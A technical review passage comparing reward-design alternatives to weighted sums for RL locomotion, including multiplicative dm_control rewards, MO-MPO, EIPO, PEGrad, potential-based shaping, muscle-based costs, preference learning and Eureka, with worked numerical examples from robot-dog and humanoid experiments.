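Instead of adding up weighted reward components, a designer can multiply them, rank them by priority, have people compare video clips of the behavior, or keep a crude reward and make the terrain harder. Some of these methods change which policy scores highest, while others mainly change how the learner reaches it. Nearly all of them still require someone to choose numbers.

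### Rewards that multiply

The Hopper that Voelcker and colleagues' model-based learners could not solve comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose rewards are designed differently from Gym's. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, explain that every benchmark reward in the suite lies between 0 and 1. The rewards are built from a function called tolerance, which returns 1 while a quantity, such as torso height, is inside a chosen range. Outside the range it returns 0, or falls off smoothly with distance if the designer sets a margin. The average and the product of these terms also lie between 0 and 1, and some of the suite's tasks use a product.

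The choice between an average and a product can reverse a ranking. Here are three invented Hoppers, with a height term and a speed term that stay constant through the episode:

| Hopper | Height term | Speed term | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops upright, slowly | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Drags itself along, fast | 0.15 | 1 | 0.575 | 0.15 |
| Stands still | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average ranks dragging first, while the product ranks hopping first. A weighted sum also ranks hopping first, but only if height gets about 52 to 57 per cent of the total weight. It ranks dragging first if height gets less than that, and standing still first if height gets more.

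Multiplying the terms at each step can also distinguish behaviors that no weighted sum of the component returns can. Suppose a Hopper stands tall and motionless for half the episode and slides flat along the ground at full speed for the other half. Its height and speed terms each average 0.5, the same as for a robot that is moderately tall and moderately fast throughout. But the product is 0 on every step, because the Hopper is never tall and fast at once.

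The drawback of multiplying the terms is that small improvements in either one barely raise the reward when both are near zero, as they are for a Hopper lying still on the ground. If the height term h and the speed term s change by small amounts Δh and Δs, the product changes by about s × Δh + h × Δs, so the change in each term is weighted by the current value of the other. The suite starts its Hopper in a random configuration and never ends an episode because of a fall, so an untrained policy may spend a lot of time where the reward is nearly flat. This could be part of the reason the learners in Voelcker and colleagues' comparison did so badly there, although the robot's extra joint is another possible reason.

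Bounded terms also make penalties easier to set. If the speed reward has no limit, a robot can go fast enough for the reward to outweigh any finite penalty for falling. If the reward is capped at 1,000 points per episode, a careful policy that scores 700 before penalties and falls in 1 per cent of episodes will beat every policy that falls in 10 per cent, provided the penalty for a fall exceeds 3,333 points. To beat every policy that falls in 2 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 30,000.

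Bounding a reward cannot supply a missing component. The suite's cheetah earns a reward equal to a tenth of its speed in metres per second, up to a speed of 10 m/s. Like HalfCheetah, it earns nothing for posture. Tassa and colleagues point out that their humanoid can solve its tasks by running backwards or sideways. They consider this an advantage because it lets researchers study how learners explore different local optima.

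A person still chooses the ranges, the margins, the shape of the fall-off and which terms to multiply. Tassa and colleagues ran several learning agents on each task and revised it until at least one agent solved it correctly and the physics looked hard to exploit. This process is more careful than any documented for the Gym weights, but it still tunes the reward to the algorithms available at the time.

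### Limits on influence

Multiplying terms works well when each has a natural range. Effort often has none, and here Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace the weight with a limit on how far each objective may pull the policy in a single update. Their algorithm, MO-MPO, first estimates for each objective k how much future reward an action leads to, written Q_k(s, a). It then shifts the old policy towards actions that are good for that objective:

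q_k(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) × exp(Q_k(s, a) / η_k)

A small η_k produces a large shift. The program sets η_k so that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between q_k and the old policy, which is zero when the two are identical, stays within a limit ε_k. Finally, it trains one new policy to imitate all the q_k without moving too far from the old policy.

Multiplying the effort penalty by ten makes both Q_k and η_k ten times larger, so their ratio stays the same. In a weighted sum, the same change would make effort count ten times as much. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on the Control Suite's humanoid, with one objective for running speed and another for small actions. They trained many policies with each method and measured the area of outcomes that at least one of those policies beat, counting from a poor reference point. The published figures imply that MO-MPO covered 59 per cent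 of the largest possible area and the weighted sum 50 per cent. With the penalty ten times larger, the shares were 69 and 26 per cent, and the policies trained on the weighted sum no longer ran well.

The limits don't correspond to any fixed set of weights, so MO-MPO changes the final policy as well as the path to it. In a toy problem with three actions, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues gradually raised one limit from zero, the final policy shifted from always choosing one action, to mixing actions, to always choosing another. With weights, the policy soon put all its probability on a single action. The limits can therefore produce compromises that a weighted sum allows only when actions have exactly equal weighted scores.

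On the humanoid, much of MO-MPO's benefit was faster learning. Its area was three times as large as the weighted sum's partway through training, but only about a tenth larger by the end. The weighted sum, however, covered the larger area when a humanoid had to imitate motion recordings, a task with five objectives that mostly agree. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say the extra area came from policies that put too much or too little emphasis on one objective. They also describe MO-MPO's runners as more natural and human-like, based on their own videos.

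Someone still has to choose the limits. The ratio between the task and effort limits sets their relative influence, which is easier to think about than an exchange rate between metres per second and squared torque. But the ratio doesn't specify outcomes. For example, an engineer can't tell from a limit of 0.1 for the task and 0.05 for effort how much battery the robot will use.

### Task first, energy second

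For energy in particular, many designers don't want a trade-off. They want the robot to do the task as well as it can and, among the ways of doing that, to pick the cheapest. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, wrote this down as a constrained problem for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1:

minimise F(π) subject to J(π) = max J(π′)

F is energy use and J is the task return. Nobody knows the maximum task return in advance, so EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization) trains a second policy π′ on the task alone and uses its return as an estimate. The main policy trains on αJ(π) − F(π), and the program adjusts α to give the task more weight when the main policy falls behind π′. In principle this changes which policy is optimal, because a slower robot that saves energy can score higher under a weighted sum but never under EIPO's target.

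In one simulated task, the robot had to run straight ahead as fast as possible. Mahankali and colleagues compared EIPO with PPO at nine fixed energy weights, with three training runs per setting. EIPO reached a peak speed of 2.86 m/s. PPO reached 2.12 m/s with no energy penalty and between 1.37 and 1.64 m/s with the other eight weights.

The fixed penalties slowed the robot, as expected. More surprisingly, PPO without a penalty trained on exactly the task reward but ended up 0.74 m/s slower than EIPO, which also optimized for energy use. As with the survival bonus for Reda and colleagues' walker, a term that the score ignores seems to have helped learning. Mahankali and colleagues suspect that the changing weight is responsible. EIPO also collects experience with two policies at every iteration, so an equal number of iterations may not mean an equal amount of experience.

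On a real Go1, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 m/s and was still accelerating when the run ended. The PPO policy reached about 1.5 m/s, but it was the second slowest of the nine in simulation. The faster PPO policies were trained without an energy penalty, and the researchers considered them unsafe to run on hardware.

EIPO still requires some hand-tuning despite its constraint. Its energy term includes a survival bonus of 200 per step, because otherwise the robot could save energy by ending the episode early. The researchers also set the energy weight's starting value to 0.005 on two tasks and 0.0002 on the other two. The task reward is hand-designed too, and multiplies forward speed by a factor that shrinks when the robot drifts or turns.

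### PEGrad's update rule

A second policy costs computing time. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, train a single policy and edit its gradient instead. Their method, PEGrad (Projecting Energy Gradients), computes two gradients at every update. g_R is the gradient of the task loss, which falls as task reward rises, and g_E is the gradient of the energy loss. PEGrad first removes from g_E the part that lies along g_R:

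g⊥ = g_E − (g_R · g_E / g_R · g_R) × g_R

It then changes the policy's parameters by

d = −η g_R − β g⊥, where β = η × min(1, ‖g_R‖ / ‖g⊥‖)

Here η is the step size, and the second formula caps the energy part of the step at the length of the task part. For example, if g_R is (3, 0) and g_E is (−4, 6), the projection gives g⊥ = (0, 6). This is twice as long as g_R, so the cap halves it to (0, 3), and d = −η × (3, 3). The task loss falls by about 9η, the same as without the energy term, because (0, 3) is perpendicular to (3, 0).

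PEGrad does the same when the two gradients agree. With g_E = (4, 6), the result is again −η × (3, 3). The gradient method by Munn and colleagues removes the opposing part only when the gradients conflict, so it would leave (4, 6) unchanged.

To a first approximation, PEGrad leaves the task's maximum unchanged but guides the learner towards policies that use less energy among those with equal task reward. The approximation holds only for small steps. The researchers also pass d to Adam, an optimiser that rescales every parameter separately, so the actual step need not stay perpendicular. Because of the cap, the energy step shrinks to zero along with the task gradient, so a learner that could no longer improve on the task would also stop saving energy. This probably rarely happens with noisy gradient estimates.

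### PEGrad in simulation and on a robot dog

Peri and colleagues measure energy as the sum of the absolute torques, because the current a motor draws is proportional to its torque. They tested PEGrad with SAC on ten simulated tasks, with three training runs per task. The tasks were walking and running for a quadruped; standing, walking, trotting and running for a dog; and standing, walking, running and sitting for a model of the Unitree H1 humanoid.

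Policies trained with PEGrad reportedly used 64 per cent less energy than those from ordinary training, at a similar return. The paper's introduction calls this figure an average, but its conclusion says "up to", so the typical saving may be smaller. On four of the six quadruped and dog tasks, PEGrad found a better combination of return and torque than any of the fixed weights tested. A fixed weight that suited one task could ruin another. For example, with a weight of 0.1, the dog still walked well but crawled when it was supposed to run.

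PEGrad also led to faster learning than the default reward on the humanoid's walking and running tasks. Peri and colleagues also tried projecting only when there was a conflict, but that version lost a lot of return on several of the four-legged tasks and earned almost nothing on the humanoid ones, where the robot fell over with its motors nearly slack. They guess that the missing cap was the cause. Munn and colleagues got good results from a conditional projection, so the condition alone is unlikely to explain the failure.

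The researchers then ran policies on a real Unitree Go2, a robot dog, and measured the battery current. The paper reports the current in milliamperes, but the unit is presumably amperes, because a few thousandths of an ampere could not power the robot.

| Controller | Standing, current | Standing, torque (Nm) | Walking, current | Walking, torque (Nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree's own | 4.03 | 3.97 | 6.46 | 4.58 |
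| PPO, no torque penalty | 3.47 | 3.47 | failed | failed |
| PPO, tuned torque penalty | 2.39 | 2.52 | 7.04 | 4.68 |
| PEGrad | 2.53 | 2.45 | 5.65 | 3.94 |

When walking, the robot drew 20 per cent less current with PEGrad than with the tuned penalty and 13 per cent less than with the manufacturer's controller. When standing, it drew slightly less with the tuned penalty. The walk covered only 3.7 metres, and the two walking currents almost overlap given their stated uncertainties (0.90 for the tuned penalty and 0.45 for PEGrad). PEGrad's saving over the tuned penalty was about 25 per cent on concrete and about 8 per cent on grass, over two trials each. Under these policies, the robot sometimes walked more slowly than commanded outdoors, which could lower the current by itself.

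PPO without a torque penalty performed the task about as well as the others in simulation, but it took large jumps and never finished the walk. So a small effort term can have little effect on the score and still determine whether the policy is usable.

Low-torque policies could also have odd gaits. In early trials with hand-written style terms, one policy raised its body as high as it could, because straighter legs need less torque, and then had to take short, rapid steps. A policy without any style reward walked on two legs and dragged the others. When the researchers added a term for left-right symmetry, the robot hopped. Peri and colleagues dealt with this by having the robot imitate recordings. Finding a better balance between effort and speed doesn't fix the style of a gait, because neither of them measures it.

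### Potential-based terms on a humanoid

The usual remedy for such gaits is to add reward terms for posture. But an added term can change which gait scores highest, unless the term is the change in a potential function from one state to the next. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested how much this matters on a simulated MIT Humanoid with ten leg joints.

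Researchers wrote a robot's reward with eight terms, then tested three more that rewarded an upright torso, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. In the direct version, the robot received the value of these three terms at every step. In the potential version, it received only the change in their value from one step to the next. The researchers trained ten policies with each version and ten without the added terms.

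All three groups reached similar scores on the original eight terms. Scores varied less between runs with the potential version (variance 0.95) than with the direct version (1.91) or with nothing added (2.03). The two versions differed more when Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weights of the added terms by factors from 0.1 to 10. The potential version gave similar results across that range, but large weights in the direct version made the robot optimize the posture terms at the expense of the task. A heavy reward for an upright torso hurt task performance most, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways.

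The average height shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The direct version ran at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the hand-picked target, while the potential version ran at 0.639 metres, which suggests the target was a little low for running.

Without the added terms, the robots ran with their legs turned inwards. Both versions corrected this. If the potential terms had left the best policy unchanged, that would mean the inward legs were a learning problem and not something the original reward preferred. But Jeon and colleagues changed the formula. Learning was unstable with a discount inside the added term, so they set γ to 1 there while the learner kept discounting at 0.99. The term they used can be split in two:

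Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01 × Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is a true potential difference. The remaining term directly rewards good posture, but at only one hundredth of Φ. Multiplying the weight by ten raises it to only a tenth of Φ, which probably explains some of the robustness. It also means the experiment cannot show whether the inward legs resulted from how the policy learned or from what the reward favored.

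The scores in this comparison are weighted sums of eight terms, with weights the researchers tuned until the robot ran reasonably well. Potential-based shaping terms make it safer to add hints to the reward, but they don't determine what the original weights should be.

### Effort and pain in simulated muscles

Another approach is to look for terms with a reason behind them. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained simulated human bodies with between 18 and 90 muscles, using only costs that a living walker plausibly has:

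r = speed reward − effort − pain

The speed reward rises to 1 at 1.2 m/s, a comfortable human walking speed, and stays at 1 for higher speeds. A robot standing still receives exp(−1.2²), or about 0.24. The incentive to stand is much weaker than on the benchmark Humanoid, where a motionless robot receives 80 per cent of the reward for walking at 1 m/s.

The effort term combines the cube of muscle activity with penalties for abrupt changes and for the number of active muscles. The pain term is the force with which a joint presses against its limit, plus any ground force above 1.2 times body weight. Schumacher and colleagues added the pain term because, without it, a walker can save muscle effort by locking its knees backwards and leaning on the joints.

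Training collapsed when a strong effort cost applied from the start. The program therefore raises the effort weight only while the walker performs well on speed, and lowers it when performance drops. Jackson and Channon's humanoids also learned better with a changing control cost, though theirs changed within each episode. Unlike the pain terms, which affect what gait is best, the adaptive weight alters the gradient early in training.

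Schumacher and colleagues measured success by comparing joint angles and ground forces with data from human walkers, rather than by return. They calculated the share of the gait cycle in which the simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average. The two simpler bodies matched for 67 and 73 per cent of the cycle, and the two with 80 or more muscles for 43 and 50 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the method's success, because they come from the most human-like policy over ten training runs, and the researchers had used human data to tune four of the cost weights. The same weights worked on all four bodies, although the body with 80 muscles, the only one simulated in MuJoCo, still swayed from side to side.

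The list of terms grew again when the task changed to fast running. The researchers dropped the effort cost, and the bodies often crossed their legs and knocked them together, hopping instead of running. The researchers added a penalty for collisions between body parts to fix this.

### Harder ground

Terrain can penalise a bad gait without adding a new term to the reward. A simulated cheetah that slides on its back does well on a flat floor but gets stuck at the first hurdle. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess and colleagues kept a simple reward for forward progress and varied the terrain with obstacles such as hurdles, gaps and walls. Their simulated robots learned to jump, crouch and turn without a separate reward for each skill. The humanoid still flailed its arms, presumably because this rarely made it hit an obstacle.

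Changing the terrain changes which policies score highest, because different policies now travel far. It also changes how easily the learner can improve, and a course that gets harder gradually makes this easier. The designer has to choose obstacles that lower the score of policies with the right faults. Tassa and colleagues credit this work as the inspiration for their software's locomotion tasks, one of which rewards a humanoid for running at a set speed down a corridor full of walls.

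### Clips, recordings and written code

When people can recognise good walking but can't write a formula for it, they can compare examples. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward from the answers. If it assigns the clips total rewards R_A and R_B, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

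exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

A neural network can learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips of the robot, which replaces the hand-set weights. The network's rewards are added up over each clip, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the two totals into the probability that a person will prefer the first clip. With totals of 2 and 1, this probability is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit people's answers, and the robot learns from the network's reward.

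On Ant, robots trained on human feedback beat robots trained on the written reward. Raters were told to prefer an Ant that stood upright, and this seems to have guided learning better than the formula's own bonus for standing upright. But both groups were scored on the written reward, so the result, like the gains in the 2019 weight search, is evidence about how well a reward guides learning, not about which behavior it scores highest. The Hopper that learned backflips in the same paper is better evidence of what feedback can add, because no benchmark formula for a backflip existed.

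Recorded movements can replace hand-written descriptions of style. Peri and colleagues drove their Go2 with the factory controller, recorded its movements, and trained a discriminator to distinguish them from the learner's. This technique, the adversarial motion prior, gave the robot a style reward of −log(1 − D), which Kostrikov and colleagues found to contain a hidden survival bonus. With the Go2's style weight of 0.4, that bonus is about 0.28 points per step when the discriminator cannot distinguish the two sets of movements (D = 0.5). A recording also ties the style to its source, so the robot learned to move like the controller it was supposed to improve on.

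Rewards for imitating recorded motion also need weights. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a humanoid on recordings using five separate measures of similarity, for joint angles, joint speeds, hands and feet, centre of mass, and body positions. They note that earlier work on such tasks relied on heavily tuned rewards. A variant of MO-MPO reduced the jitter in the humanoid's feet without that tuning.

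Language models can write the reward formula. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues gave a language model the source code of a simulated task, had it write several reward functions, trained robots on each, and fed the results back for another round. They judged the candidates by a separate measure of the task, which for running robots was forward speed. This avoids scoring on the standard return, but a humanoid that spins as it moves forward quickly would still score well. The reward code usually still contains weights, but the model chooses them. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) scores its candidates on tracking error and falls. These measures suit a robot that has to follow commands better than speed alone does, but they also don't measure how the gait looks.

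### Reward lists on real robots

Robots trained in simulation for use in the real world still mostly learn from weighted sums, usually with more terms than the benchmarks have. Mahankali and colleagues say the field built up the common terms gradually. The table lists all the reward terms for Peri and colleagues' Go2 robot when trained with an ordinary torque penalty. The last two columns give worked examples, assuming the formulas use metres, radians and newton metres.

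| Term | Weight | Example | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded velocity | 1.5 | standing still when told to walk at 0.5 m/s | 0.55 |
| Matching the commanded turn | 0.75 | going straight as told | 0.75 |
| Resembling the recordings | 0.4 | discriminator undecided | 0.28 |
| Time each foot spends in the air | 0.25 | one foot lands 0.1 s after the threshold | 0.03 |
| Vertical velocity | −2 | 0.3 m/s | −0.18 |
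| Speed of roll and pitch | −0.05 | 1 rad/s | −0.05 |
| Tilt | −2.5 | 0.2 rad | −0.10 |
| Torque | −0.0002 | twelve motors at 5 Nm | −0.06 |

PEGrad removes the last line and keeps the other seven, so the claim that it needs no tuning applies only to the balance between task and energy.

On the first two lines, a Go2 that stands still when told to walk straight at 0.5 m/s earns 1.30 of the 2.25 points available for following commands, or 58 per cent. It also avoids most of the penalties, and the discriminator may give it a fairly high score because the recordings include standing. The Go2 learned to walk anyway. Standing still at a command of 1 m/s would earn only 0.03 on the first line, so faster commands give a much clearer signal to move.

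Jeon and colleagues used eleven reward terms for their humanoid, compared with four for the benchmark Ant. The eleven included separate penalties for the first and second differences between successive actions, for torque, and for approaching the limits of the motors and joints. Most of the additional terms penalize behavior that could break a physical machine, which isn't a concern for a simulated Ant.

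The best evidence for a shorter list of reward terms comes from another experiment by Mahankali and colleagues, who trained the Go1 to follow speed and turning commands with only a tracking reward and an energy term. PPO did poorly with these two terms, but EIPO performed about as well as PPO with a long list of shaped terms from earlier work. It was better at high forward speeds, worse on fast turns, and used no more energy. The real robot walked at low speed and galloped at high speed, though no reward term specified a gallop. Replacing the energy term with a small penalty on torques, actions and joint accelerations worked nearly as well, so the choice of secondary term may matter less than how the algorithm handles it. The short list did rely on two termination rules, which ended an episode if anything but a foot touched the ground or if power exceeded 800 watts.

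More recent papers tend to keep most of the reward terms and change how they interact. Munn and colleagues' 2025 method keeps all the terms and edits the gradients, and the 2026 work on lunar robots turns every penalty into a bounded positive reward. Peri and colleagues suggest going further by applying PEGrad repeatedly, in order of priority, with a separate value estimate for each term, but they haven't tried it. An order is easier to state than a set of weights, but eight terms can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and it isn't obvious whether a robot dog's tilt should take priority over how long its feet stay in the air.
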